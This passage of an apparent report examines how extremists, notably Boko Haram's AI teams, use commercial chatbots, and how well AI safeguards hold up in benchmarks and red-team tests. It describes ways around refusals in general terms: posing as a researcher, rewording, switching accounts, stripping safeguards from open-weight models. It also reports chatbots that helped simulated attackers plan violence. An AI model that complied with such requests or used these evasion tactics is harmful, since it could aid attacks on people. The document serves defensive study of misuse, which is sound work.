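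The link between AI and an attack can be slight. DW's examples include a man suspected of starting the 2025 Pacific Palisades fire in California. He had used ChatGPT to generate pictures of burning cities and had asked it about legal responsibility for a fire caused by a fallen cigarette. Neither the pictures nor the answer would have helped anyone light a fire. Adding up the deaths in cases like these shows how much violence involved someone who used AI, but not how many people would have survived without AI.

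Broekaert and Webber found that documented plots involving commercial AI tools increased significantly during 2025, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal. Plotters used the tools to speed up their research, picture how an attack might unfold and get interactive guidance. Some increase was likely even if AI gave plotters no special advantage, because more people were using chatbots for ordinary research.

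These cases can provide the chat logs that Juelich's interviews lack. An expert told a British parliamentary inquiry in late 2025 that court filings increasingly contain conversations in which suspects ask for bomb-making instructions or for justification of an attack. A logged request doesn't mean the model complied, and DW notes that security agencies often don't release enough information to tell whether it did. Court cases also mostly exclude plotters whom the police never identify.

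Using a chatbot may help someone avoid the police. *AI and Bomb Plots*, a technical report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, separates two ways future models could increase the risk of bombings. They could make plotters more skilled or harder to detect, either by giving advice on secrecy or by reducing the need to contact other people. Contacts are dangerous because one of them may work for the police, as Khattab's members discovered. But a person who consults a chatbot on a company's servers may leave a record there, so the advantage depends partly on whether the company looks for such conversations and reports them.

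### Why trained groups are harder to stop

If finding a way past a model's refusals takes 30 hours, a lone plotter may give up or look elsewhere. But if one member of an AI team does the work and the team then answers questions for 100 commanders, the organisation spends only 18 minutes per commander on getting past the safeguard. It spends even less if a trainer abroad already knows a way.

Steph Guerra of the research organisation RAND draws a similar distinction for biological weapons, in a passage that ADF Magazine quotes in its article on Boko Haram. She argues that cutting off materials and information may stop an individual with few resources, but that a well-funded group is harder to stop and may respond more to higher costs or a greater chance of being caught.

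Some extremists get part of this advantage without joining a formal unit. Staff at Moonshot, an organisation that fights online threats, told DW they had seen Telegram channels devoted to AI, where extremists shared prompts and links to conversations, worked together to get the answers they wanted, and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. One Islamic State affiliate has ranked mainstream chatbots in its magazine and recommended privacy-focused tools for "sensitive queries", according to Newser's *ISIS Affiliate Pushes Recruits to Embrace AI*. The affiliate evidently worries about who can read its followers' questions, much as the neo-Nazi groups that left Telegram worried about what the company would tell the police.

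GNET's 2026 work also describes extremists learning from cybercriminals, who have been trying to get past AI safeguards for years and discuss their results on forums. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of those discussions, found that early successes gave way to widespread frustration after late 2024. Methods became hard to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. The study concludes that safeguards have effectively slowed novices who want to use AI for cybercrime at scale. Experienced programmers were less affected because they mostly asked coding questions that safeguards don't block.

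This fits the accounts from Nigeria better than it might seem to. Most of the AI use that Juelich's interviewees described took place before or around the time forum users began to complain. Boko Haram also had several people looking for methods, and trainers to consult, which a novice on a forum lacks. A method that stops working after three days is nearly useless to a novice who took a month to find it, but an organisation with that help may be able to replace it in time. Whether Boko Haram did so after 2024 is unknown, because only one of the former members could speak about 2025.

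The forum evidence also has gaps. People who find a reliable method have a reason to keep it secret, since a company that reads about it can block it. Forum complaints may therefore overstate how well safeguards work against skilled groups. They are better evidence about novices, who depend on what others share.

An AI team also gives a company more to detect. If ten people use a few dozen accounts to ask about captured weapons, explosives and trenches, the combined pattern is much more suspicious than any one question. OpenAI told the Washington Examiner that it can disable accounts and block related ones. Losing accounts could hurt a centralised team more than a scattered movement, because ordinary fighters depend on the team's access. But the Boko Haram teams spread their accounts across several companies, so no single company could see the whole pattern.

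### What can AI companies see?

Developers have the chat logs that outside researchers want. Anthropic and OpenAI publish threat reports about misuse found on their services. Anthropic told the Washington Examiner that it uses automated safeguards, threat intelligence teams and outside partners to find dangerous activity. But the threat reports, like Facebook's proactive rate, leave out any misuse the company failed to detect.

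Even a company that finds a suspicious account may not know who is behind it. A question about motorcycle jumps means little until someone connects it with a raid in northeast Nigeria. Intelligence agencies may make that connection, but they don't normally see the conversation. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, has proposed a centre where cleared officials and company representatives could combine this information. She told the Washington Examiner that interviews like Juelich's were imperfect on their own but could be very valuable alongside other intelligence.

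Even with better information, companies' safeguards would still differ. Juelich argues that strong safeguards at one developer don't make society safer if others neglect theirs. The cybercrime study lends this some support, since many forum users reported that one major model had lighter safeguards than its competitors. Strong safeguards at one company may still deter a lone user who has only used that company's chatbot, but they do less against an AI team that subscribes to six chatbots.

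### Does AI transform terrorism or make it more efficient?

Some terrorism researchers expect AI to have a modest effect. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, published in May 2026, argues that generative AI does more to make terrorists efficient than to transform terrorism. It contrasts AI with earlier technologies that did transform terrorism. Television brought the spectacle of attacks into people's homes. From the 1990s, digital technology allowed loose networks to replace closely knit organisations and operate worldwide, and social media later allowed a terrorist brand to exist online as well as on the ground.

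The accounts from Nigeria don't describe a change on that scale. Boko Haram was already using bombs and drones and raiding army bases, and AI gave it advice on doing so. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, likewise predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary" and that terrorists will rely overwhelmingly on commercial models and other widely available tools, as Boko Haram did.

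Juelich calls AI an "operational assistant" rather than a revolution, and criticises the public focus on catastrophic weapons for distracting from everyday uses. She disagrees with earlier analysts mainly about pace. They expected terrorists to adopt AI slowly and mostly for propaganda, but she found organised training within about a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A sceptic can accept that finding and still doubt that the training made Boko Haram much more dangerous.

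Efficiency may also matter more to an insurgent group than to a lone attacker planning a single attack, because the group benefits from faster research in every raid. If it learns to attack with 20 fighters instead of 200, the same force could in principle mount ten raids at once, but it would still need enough commanders, vehicles and weapons for all ten, which a chatbot can't supply.

Some former members told Juelich that the group had previously considered weapons that could kill thousands, although its use of AI remained conventional. According to ADF Magazine, neither faction has managed to acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that technical knowledge has rarely been the only obstacle to catastrophic terrorism. Many groups don't want to alienate the communities that supply their recruits and money, and those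 that do want such a weapon still need materials and a capable organisation. AI appears to be lowering the knowledge barrier, but whether that leads to successful attacks depends on these other obstacles. According to The Decoder, some researchers worry more about specialised AI systems for the life sciences than about chatbots, which mostly make existing knowledge easier to find.

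## How well do AI models' safeguards hold up in tests?

Testers can count a model's refusals more reliably than the former Boko Haram members could recall them. On 1 July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism published the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, which it calls the first test built specifically to assess AI for terrorist misuse. Its staff put nearly 2,500 questions to 27 models and graded the answers. Four were closed models, available only through a company's own service. The other 23 were open-weight models, from small ones that run on a home computer to some of the largest available.

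### What the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark found

The testers listed about 150 ways to misuse AI for terrorism and covered 26 of them in this first run. Every test was a single question in English, with no follow-up and no second try after a refusal. The testers stated a wish to cause harm in some requests, gave no purpose in others, and presented themselves as researchers in the rest.

The models fully refused 57% of the time, according to Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026). Another 15% of responses opened with a refusal or warning but then supplied the content. A grader who read only the opening words would have put the refusal rate at 72%.

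The testers measured uplift by grading how far the model's answer went beyond what a competent person could find on the web in a similar time. They used software to run the equivalent searches and collect the results. For the most dangerous weapons, they also considered whether the answer was accurate, since false instructions give no uplift. About a third of all responses gave some uplift (32%, according to DW). If full refusals gave none, roughly three-quarters of the remaining responses were more useful than a search.

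That result depends on how good the comparison search was. Someone who spent a week looking, or who already knew the subject, would find more than the software did, which would shrink the model's advantage. The measure therefore reflects both the time a model saves and its ability to provide knowledge that people would struggle to find at all.

When the testers presented a request as research, compliance rose from 17% to 42%, although the technical content was the same. A stated purpose is a poor basis for deciding whether to comply because a user can easily change it. But developers can't simply ignore it, since many people who say they are researchers are telling the truth.

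Refusal rates also varied by subject. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or acquiring firearms. They answered roughly two-thirds of requests about operational security and planning. Developers seem to have concentrated on the questions they most expected, but many of the questions Boko Haram reportedly asked were about ordinary military problems.

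### Why the average says little about any one model

Two of the 27 models, whose safeguards third parties had removed, complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Leaving them out would raise the average refusal rate only from 57% to about 61%, assuming every model received the same number of questions. The other models still differed widely. Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with MiniMax from China close behind. The two models without safeguards ranked lowest, along with two from the French company Mistral.

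Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public sources, and the other 12 gave none. The average refusal rate of 57% describes neither group well. We also can't infer from it how the four closed models did as a set, because the average would be the same whether they refused 90% of requests and the open-weight models 51%, or they refused 40% and the open-weight models 60%.

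Scores for individual models are rough too. Each model answered only about 90 questions, so a measured refusal rate of 90% could easily be six points too high or too low. The questions covered 26 kinds of misuse, so each model answered only three or four of each kind, which is too few to show where it is weakest.

Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a conservative floor because real users can rephrase a question or ask for more detail. That description is fair for what the models will write. But the test graded only the answers, not whether a company would notice the account and close it, so it doesn't establish how far an attacker would get on a monitored service.

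### A larger run in October

Tech Against Terrorism later tested more than 130 models, and three in five failed. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* defines failure as a score below 90 out of 100, or "one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject". A model with a 1% chance of completely answering each of 200 questions on such subjects would have an 87% chance of failing. A strict rule makes sense where one answer could contribute to many deaths. But the share of models that failed can't be compared with July's share of responses that gave uplift, so it isn't evidence that safeguards got worse over the summer.

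Every model stripped of its safeguards failed. Kitson (2026), in *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, which scored 97 in its original form and about 3 when stripped. Meta replied that it tests its systems rigorously and that its terms prohibit illegal use, but neither measure can stop a modified copy from answering on someone else's computer.

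On Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, Tech Against Terrorism also counted more than 29,000 repositories promoting models without censorship or safety measures. Apart from one extremist chatbot, it found no evidence that extremist organisations were using such models. That may be because commercial chatbots already answer enough of their questions, or because a model running on a private computer leaves little for researchers to find.

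### Ten chatbots and a would-be attacker

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, worked with CNN on a test closer to how people ordinarily use chatbots. The researchers held conversations in which the user showed signs of wanting to commit violence, rather than asking isolated questions. They posed as 13-year-old boys and tried 18 scenarios on ten popular services, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. The scenarios reflected real types of attack in the United States and Europe, including school shootings and knife attacks.

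The chatbots gave assistance about 75% of the time and discouraged the user about 12% of the time. Eight of the ten regularly helped. Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more often than not, and only Claude reliably tried to talk the user out of violence. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that DeepSeek ended a conversation about choosing a long-range rifle with "Happy (and safe) shooting!" A hunter could reasonably ask about rifles, but this user's earlier messages should have changed the response. The test therefore exposed a weakness that single questions can't.

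CCDH recorded whether a chatbot assisted, while Tech Against Terrorism asked whether its answer was better than a web search, so the 75% figure does not mean that these chatbots were more than twice as dangerous as the models in the July benchmark. A chatbot that gives out a public address has assisted, but its answer may be no better than a web search. The ten services also included Character.AI and Replika, which people use mainly for role-play and companionship.

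Gizmodo found the results troubling but thought the test was limited in scope and statistical rigour. In response to the results, Meta said it had fixed the problem, Microsoft said new safety features had improved its Copilot chatbot, and Google and OpenAI said they had since introduced newer models. Character.AI pointed to its disclaimers that conversations with its characters are fictional. Repeating the same 18 scenarios on the newer models would be a simple way to check how much they have improved.

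### Testers who don't give up after a refusal

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tried to imitate a more determined user. In April 2026 its investigators randomly assigned ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to one of two scenarios, a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid. They used well-known techniques for getting past safeguards, and within 12 hours they had obtained information from these services that could help someone plan and carry out an attack, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

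The GAO's investigators checked the instructions through their own research and surveillance and consulted the commander of a big-city bomb squad, so the results are more convincing than those of a test in which graders only judge whether an answer looks dangerous. But the GAO ran the experiment once on each service and did not disclose which service produced which result. If each attempt had the same chance of success, four successes out of four would be compatible with a true chance from about 50% to 100%. The test shows that a persistent user could succeed against leading models, but it doesn't establish how they rank. All four companies told the GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring.

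### What the strongest filters achieve

The best published results come from filters built for a few subjects where misuse could be catastrophic. Researchers at Anthropic described one such system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). They first wrote plain-language rules for what was forbidden, such as making a chemical weapon, and what was allowed, such as chemistry homework. They then used a language model to generate many example requests and answers from those rules.

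The researchers used these examples to train two classifiers. One checks the user's request, and the other scores the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway through. When the rules change, developers can generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without first collecting real cases of misuse.

In an automated test with 10,000 prompts designed to get past safeguards, 86% succeeded against the model without the filters and 4.4% succeeded with them. Human testers then looked for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that gets a model to answer nearly any forbidden question. Anthropic has published results for three versions of its filters:

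| Version tested | Effort by human testers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2024 | More than 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Public demonstration, February 2025 | About 3,700 hours | Four people passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026 | More than 1,700 hours | No method drew fully detailed answers to all eight target questions |

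The 2026 version evaluates each answer together with the conversation that led to it, because an answer can look harmless on its own. A classifier that needs little computing power checks all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. The testers failed to beat this version, but they spent about half as long on it as on the one in the public demonstration, so their failure is weaker evidence than it would be after equal effort.

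Other defences have done much worse. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had let almost no attacks succeed in their original published tests. Attackers who could adapt their methods succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

Government testing provides a check on companies' figures. The UK AI Security Institute, which often tests models before release, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it examined, but that finding one was taking longer. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to defeat one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to defeat those of another model released six months later.

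A novice would probably need far longer than seven hours. Government testers also sometimes get information about a system that outsiders lack, so their times may not apply even to equally skilled outside attackers. Anthropic told CyberScoop that deeper access could help government testers find more sophisticated weaknesses. The testers' work with the company uncovered one universal jailbreak so serious that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of trying to patch them.

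These results are compatible with the GAO's because the tests covered different threats. Anthropic built and tested its filters mainly against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while the GAO asked about bombings and the electrical grid. The UK institute likewise found that protection varied greatly from one kind of misuse to another, so a model may reliably block questions about nerve agents and still answer ones that would help someone plan a shooting.

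Requests for help with conventional attacks are also harder to filter. Few people have a harmless reason to ask for detailed instructions on producing a nerve agent, so a filter can block nearly all such requests without inconveniencing many users. But novelists, hunters, security guards and event organisers have good reasons to ask about weapons, crowds or the layout of a building. A filter strict enough to stop every attacker who asked about these subjects would also block many legitimate users.

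### The cost of refusing too much

The 2024 prototype of Anthropic's filters refused too many harmless requests for everyday use. On a sample of real traffic, an improved version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points compared with using no filters, which was not a statistically significant increase. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reported that the 2026 version refused 0.05% of real traffic.

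Even a low rate of wrongful blocking affects many people on a popular service. If users made 100 million harmless requests a day, a filter that blocked 0.38% of them would stop 380,000 requests, and one that blocked 0.05% would stop 50,000. Real attackers are rare, as extremist posts are on social media, so most of the people a filter stops may be innocent. Wrongful blocks would probably fall mainly on people whose work touches on forbidden subjects, such as chemists, historians of terrorism and content moderators.

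Tech Against Terrorism's July benchmark can't measure this burden because all its requests were harmful. A model that refused everything would have come first. A developer could also close the gap between 17% and 42% by making its model refuse genuine researchers, which would improve its score but make it less useful for studying terrorism. A fairer test would pair each harmful request with a similar harmless one and report the errors on both, so that a model would have to tell the two apart to score well.

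Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Claude had been among the safest models in the July benchmark and the best in CCDH's test. The pause suggests that Anthropic doesn't think doing better than its competitors is enough for the models it plans to release next.

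Delaying a model's release lets a company improve its filters first, instead of accepting either more misuse or more wrongful refusals. But a delay doesn't affect models that are already available or stop other developers from releasing theirs. Outsiders could more easily judge whether the filters had improved enough if Anthropic published both how much misuse the filters missed and how many harmless requests they blocked.

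### Bans, fast updates and shared signals

A company that fails to block one dangerous answer can still close the user's account before they get another, look for other accounts the same person controls, and report a serious threat to the police. These measures make repeated attempts harder, as bans do on social media, but the tests above reveal little about them. According to ABC News, Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with help from its model. The disclosure shows that the company can detect some such attempts, though not what share of them it finds.

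Detection also helps only if somebody acts on it. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes a shooting in which the attacker had allegedly used ChatGPT to plan the attack. OpenAI did not contact local police, although its safety team had recommended doing so. Companies have to set a threshold for such reports, as they do for a classifier. If they wait for a definite plan, they may be too late, but if they report every violent conversation, the police will receive many false alarms about fiction, anger and dark jokes, and people in distress may stop confiding in chatbots.

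Fast updates to safeguards can stop an attack method from spreading after somebody discovers it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) gave defenders one example of each of several attack strategies, had a language model generate many similar ones, and trained an input classifier on the results. The best version cut the success rate of those strategies more than 240-fold, and that of unfamiliar variants more than 15-fold.

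This helps explain why people on cybercrime forums complained that methods stopped working within days. But defenders need that first example, and a group that keeps its method private may never provide one. Updates also don't reach copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

Sharing what they see could help companies learn about private methods sooner and more easily spot groups that spread their accounts across several services, as Boko Haram's teams reportedly did. According to GNET (2026), nearly all the leading AI developers or their parent companies have now joined GIFCT. In early 2026, GIFCT set up the Signals Community of Practice, where companies can build a shared understanding of threats within legal and ethical limits. Developers of leading models also exchange safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that does not focus on terrorism.

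Macdonald and Czerwinsky, who compared how four kinds of extremists use AI, recommend in a second article for VOX-Pol that AI developers and social media platforms routinely share signals. They also want contributions from outside researchers and violence-prevention workers, who follow small websites that are unlikely to join any formal scheme. A researcher might see a group's followers discussing a new use of AI before any company recognises it in its own records.

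AI companies have less to share than social media platforms do, because they seldom have a known file to hash. The most useful signal may be a suspect's account details or a description of a conversation, which are far more sensitive than a hash. A mistaken warning could also lock an innocent person out of several services at once. Companies can share general descriptions of new methods with less risk, but those won't identify a particular attacker. None of these schemes has published figures on how much misuse it has prevented.

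### Should tests distinguish between types of extremist?

Macdonald and Czerwinsky also argue that developers should stop testing for "violent extremist content" as a single category. The groups they studied used different language, symbols and styles, and wanted to use AI for different purposes. Safeguards that screen for famous names, slogans, weapons or attack plans will miss much of what these groups make.

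A test that asked a model only for pictures of masked gunmen and flags, for example, would miss the jihadists' lions and the extreme right's cute scenes of mass killers. Specialists on each movement could write more realistic requests and recognise when an innocent-looking answer served an extremist purpose.

Developers publish little about how they test for extremism. GNET examined their system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety tests. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 lists extremism as a category of disallowed content, and Anthropic's cards for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 mention it as a scenario for red teaming. Google's card for Gemini 3.5 Flash has no similar language. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic defines extremism in these cards, so readers can't tell whether a good result covers incels, neo-Nazis, jihadists or all of them. Macdonald and Czerwinsky want developers to publish the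 details of specific evaluations in system cards and transparency reports.

The Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the international response to the 2019 mosque attacks, is working with Digital Public Square on a benchmark that simulates whole conversations, including some in which the simulated user glorifies terrorist attacks. Testers can observe how a chatbot responds as the conversation develops. A test made up of separate requests for instructions would miss a chatbot that never explains how to make a bomb but agrees, message after message, that a user's enemies deserve to die.

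Tailored tests would be much larger than the July benchmark. Covering four types of extremist, 26 kinds of misuse, three stated purposes and five languages, with one question for each combination, would take 1,560 questions per model, compared with about 90 in July. Adding a harmless counterpart to each would double that. Software can generate many of these questions and grade the answers, but specialists would still have to check that the requests were realistic and the grades correct.

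Testers would also need to replace the questions regularly, because extremists' language changes and developers can train a model to refuse questions they have already seen. Testers could keep some questions secret to prevent such training, but outsiders would then be less able to check whether the test was fair.

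## Which lessons from moderation carry over to frontier AI models?

Extremists respond to a chatbot's refusal in some of the ways they respond to a deleted post. They reword the request, open another account or try a different company. Ten years of content moderation might therefore help predict how AI safeguards will fail, but some of the lessons are misleading because a chatbot's answer differs from a propaganda video. The table compares five patterns from moderation with the evidence on AI models up to December 2026.

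| Pattern | Moderation record | Prediction for AI models | Evidence so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap methods come first | Extremists used blurred logos, screen recordings, new words and spare accounts | Users reword, lie about their purpose, retry or switch accounts | Claiming to be a researcher raised compliance from 17% to 42%; former Boko Haram members describe switching accounts | Carries over |
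| Working methods spread through groups | Supporters copied disguises that stayed online | One person's discovery serves many others | Trainers taught Boko Haram's AI teams; Telegram channels share prompts | Carries over, but methods need teachers |
| Defences decay unless updated | Supporters changed methods faster than Facebook could retrain classifiers | Fixed safeguards fail more often over time | Adaptive attackers beat most of 12 published defences; retraining on new examples helps | Likely, but long-term data are lacking |
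| Attackers shift to what the rules do not cover | Groups posted milder or ambiguous material | Users ask for ordinary tactical and planning help | Models refuse most requests about explosives but answer most about operational security | The gap is real; the shift is unproven |
| Pressure moves users to weaker services | Groups moved to Telegram, Gab and decentralised services | Users move to laxer chatbots, then to open-weight models | Boko Haram's teams tried other companies' chatbots; little sign yet of a move to open-weight models | Half supported |

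### How well do the patterns fit?

The clearest parallel is that simple methods can work against both moderation systems and frontier models. *Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026) describes a February 2026 exercise in which Alice, an AI safety company, tested whether leading models would help a lone attacker seeking weapons of mass destruction or powerful explosives. Its testers repeatedly got operational guidance using non-technical methods.

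Such tests show that simple methods work, but they don't show that real attackers try them first. The best evidence on real attackers is still the interviews with former Boko Haram members. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) dates those interviews to summer 2025 and early 2026, so the interviewees were mostly recalling methods that were one to three years old.

Computed attacks may also stay rare because calculating the most damaging change to a request is much easier with a copy of the model, and companies don't release copies of their closed models. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has a copy, but can remove the safeguards instead of evading them. Computed attacks on closed models are still possible, because an attack computed on one model sometimes works on another.

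Islamic State supporters could copy disguises that they saw working on Facebook, but chatbot users cannot see strangers' conversations, so a method usually spreads among them only if somebody passes it on. Boko Haram's AI teams answered commanders' questions and also trained them, and HSToday reports that this arrangement makes the capability more durable than any one member's knowledge.

Teaching also exposes a group, because trainers have to stay in contact with trainees and an informant can join a channel that shares prompts, as happened in Khattab's chat groups. AI companies may therefore face fewer but better organised copycats than social platforms did. Juelich wants developers to test their models against trained groups that "share methods, switch accounts and keep coming back".

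The prediction about decay has weaker support. Attackers who adapt can defeat a fixed defence, but their methods also stop working once a company responds, as users of cybercrime forums complained. A company can respond faster when the attacks have more in common. Kelley and colleagues mention a day in 2023 when a single viral meme led to a million reports to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material. Staff could manage the reports only because software grouped them automatically.

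Harmful requests to a chatbot are rarely identical, but those that use the same trick may be similar enough for a classifier to learn to recognize them from a few examples. A company can also update a hosted model for every user at once. It then has to check that the fix still works in its next model, which may arrive within months.

To measure how safeguards decay, researchers would have to attack the same safeguards repeatedly over a long period. The UK AI Security Institute measured how long its attacks took on two different models, so its results show what a better defence can achieve but don't show what happens to a defence that its developer neglects.

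Heath found that the main risk frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't treat terrorism as a risk area of its own. OpenAI's framework mentions terrorists only as people who might seek weapons of mass destruction or powerful explosives. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to give conventional attacks similar importance to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones.

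Part of this gap is deliberate. A biological attack could kill far more people than a shooting, so it makes sense to build the strongest filters for biology first. The gap also doesn't prove that attackers switched to less filtered topics. Boko Haram's commanders would probably have asked how to cross a trench even if the chatbots had answered every question about explosives. Showing a switch would require records of what the same users asked before and after a company tightened its rules.

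### Where the comparison breaks down

Propaganda has to stay recognisable to its audience, which limits how far extremists can alter it to evade moderation on social media. This limit is much weaker for a chatbot request, which has no human audience. Its author can make it as ugly or confusing as they like, provided the model can still interpret it.

If an attacker disguises a request too heavily, the model may misunderstand it and answer the wrong question. A model that can understand a disguised request can also, in principle, recognise that it should refuse. Whether it does depends on whether its developer trained it to apply the same rules to hidden meanings as to plain words. Better understanding could therefore help defenders as well as attackers, whereas a simple perceptual hash does not interpret content at all.

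An attacker also needs fewer successes to get dangerous instructions from a chatbot than to spread propaganda on a platform. Suppose supporters upload a propaganda video 1,000 times and each copy that gets through draws 50 views. If the platform blocks 99% of the copies, the video gets 500 views instead of 50,000. Now suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot for the same dangerous instructions and its safeguards block 99% of the requests. Ten people still get the instructions, and any of them can share the instructions with the other 990.

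A failure rate that looks excellent for moderation may be unacceptable for an AI model, mainly when the information is dangerous on its own and easy to copy. But many plots need a long series of answers about different problems, and wrong or incomplete answers can ruin them.

Suppose a project depends on 20 answers, a single error is enough to make it fail, and the user can't check any of them. If errors are independent, the chance that all 20 answers are right changes sharply with the model's accuracy:

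| Accuracy of each answer | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 99% | 82% |

Unreliable models give poor guidance on complicated tasks, which limits misuse, but this protection shrinks quickly as models improve. It is also weaker against someone who can test each answer before moving on. Testing software can be quick and safe, but testing Boko Haram's motorcycle jumps was slow and dangerous.

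Companies that host chatbots also have an advantage over social platforms, because they can see a user's plans develop across messages, while a platform usually sees only a finished post. If a user mentions a grudge on Monday and asks about a school's layout on Thursday, a system that checks both messages has much better evidence than a filter that checks only the second.

AI companies, however, lose some of the behavioural evidence that social media platforms use. In *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, a former member of Meta's generative AI safety team recalls that platforms came to rely on behaviour because extremists and other rule-breakers could disguise content so easily. A classifier could look for sudden, coordinated resharing and almost ignore the posts' content. Most chatbot conversations involve one person and one model, so they produce no pattern of resharing. Companies can still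 look for links between accounts, but they have to depend more on the words, which attackers can easily change.

A company can also close a chatbot user's account, but the user loses only saved conversations and perhaps a month's subscription, not an audience. Making new accounts hard to open therefore matters more for a chatbot than for a social platform.

### Would stricter chatbots push extremists to open-weight models?

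In Mitts's theory of migration, extremist groups look for the service with the best mix of reach and tolerance. Chatbot users don't need reach, so they probably look for a mix of capability and tolerance. A chatbot with 1,000 users can be as useful to a plotter as one with a billion, and a plotter who leaves a strict service has no audience to lose. Switching should therefore be easier than it was for the jihadists who stayed on Telegram.

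Open-weight models are the closest match to a platform without moderators. A developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, and they can remove its safeguards. Companies and governments have more control over hosted models. Heath notes that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 temporarily came under export controls in June 2026, but no publicly documented case involves using such controls to keep an AI model from terrorists.

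A user who moves to an open-weight model gives up fairly little capability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index that scores old and new models on a common scale, and measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

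These figures grow by one day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI finds an average of about four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 tests and found a gap of 4–6 months on tests with public questions but 8–10 months on those with private ones. Developers can prepare a model for public questions, even by accident, so the private tests may be a better guide to how a model would handle an unfamiliar problem.

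None of these indexes measures how useful a model is to a terrorist, and removing safeguards can make a model perform worse. Still, if a gap of three to ten months holds, a closed model's refusals mainly delay access to dangerous abilities. The delay can be valuable if governments and companies use it to prepare, for instance by improving controls on dangerous materials. Raschka points out that AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would give them more time to prepare.

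For many tasks, even a gap of several months between open and closed models may not matter. Answering a question about why a captured weapon jams, for example, doesn't require the best model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) concludes that both kinds of model can do tasks that take a skilled person less than eight hours. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but its estimate of the gap, about 4.4 months, is close to Epoch AI's.

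Inconvenience is the larger obstacle. The biggest open-weight models have a trillion or more parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Stored at half a byte each, a trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary laptop's memory. A group could use a smaller model, which would be less capable, or rent powerful computers, which would create payment records and give the hosting company a chance to notice. The group would also need someone to install the model and keep it running, and might lose the search tools and phone apps that come with a commercial chatbot.

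A third party could remove most of these obstacles by offering a model without safeguards through a paid website. That service would be the nearest equivalent to a lenient social platform, and using it would take no more skill than using ChatGPT. But users would again depend on a company that could keep records, close accounts or come under pressure from the police.

CSIS expects terrorists to use open-source tools alongside commercial ones. Tech Against Terrorism has found little sign of extremist organisations using models without safeguards, but these groups have so far had little reason to switch from commercial chatbots.

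The capability gap between closed and open models could also widen. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* suggests that closed developers may gain an advantage by training directly on feedback from their users. People who left a closed chatbot for an open model would then give up more capability, which would make the closed chatbot's safeguards more effective.

Stricter safeguards could therefore both help and harm. Some novices would give up, while an organised group might run a model on its own computer, where no company could see its questions. Police faced a similar problem when neo-Nazi groups left Telegram for a more private service. There is too little evidence to say how many people would give up and how many would move.

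Some protection might survive a model's open release. The Center for AI Safety describes work by O'Brien and colleagues, who removed documents about dangerous subjects before training a model. The filtered model did as well as an unfiltered one on ordinary tests, but it was much slower to learn the missing material when the researchers tried to retrain it for harmful use. Social platforms have no equivalent, since they can't stop a propagandist from knowing how to make a video.

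Filtering works best for specialised knowledge that few legitimate users need, such as how to make a biological weapon. It can't remove general reasoning about vehicles, schedules or teamwork without ruining the model. It also can't change models that people have already downloaded. Mozilla reports that politicians in Washington considered banning open weights in 2026 but decided against it, so new open-weight models will probably keep appearing.

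### What should AI companies copy from platforms?

Several people who worked on platform safety want AI companies to avoid repeating the platforms' mistakes. *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* (Vykhrest, 2025) draws on experience at TikTok and the Council of Europe. It recommends bringing subject experts into safety teams, designing safeguards before release, publishing test results, preparing for unexpected harms and consulting the people a product might hurt.

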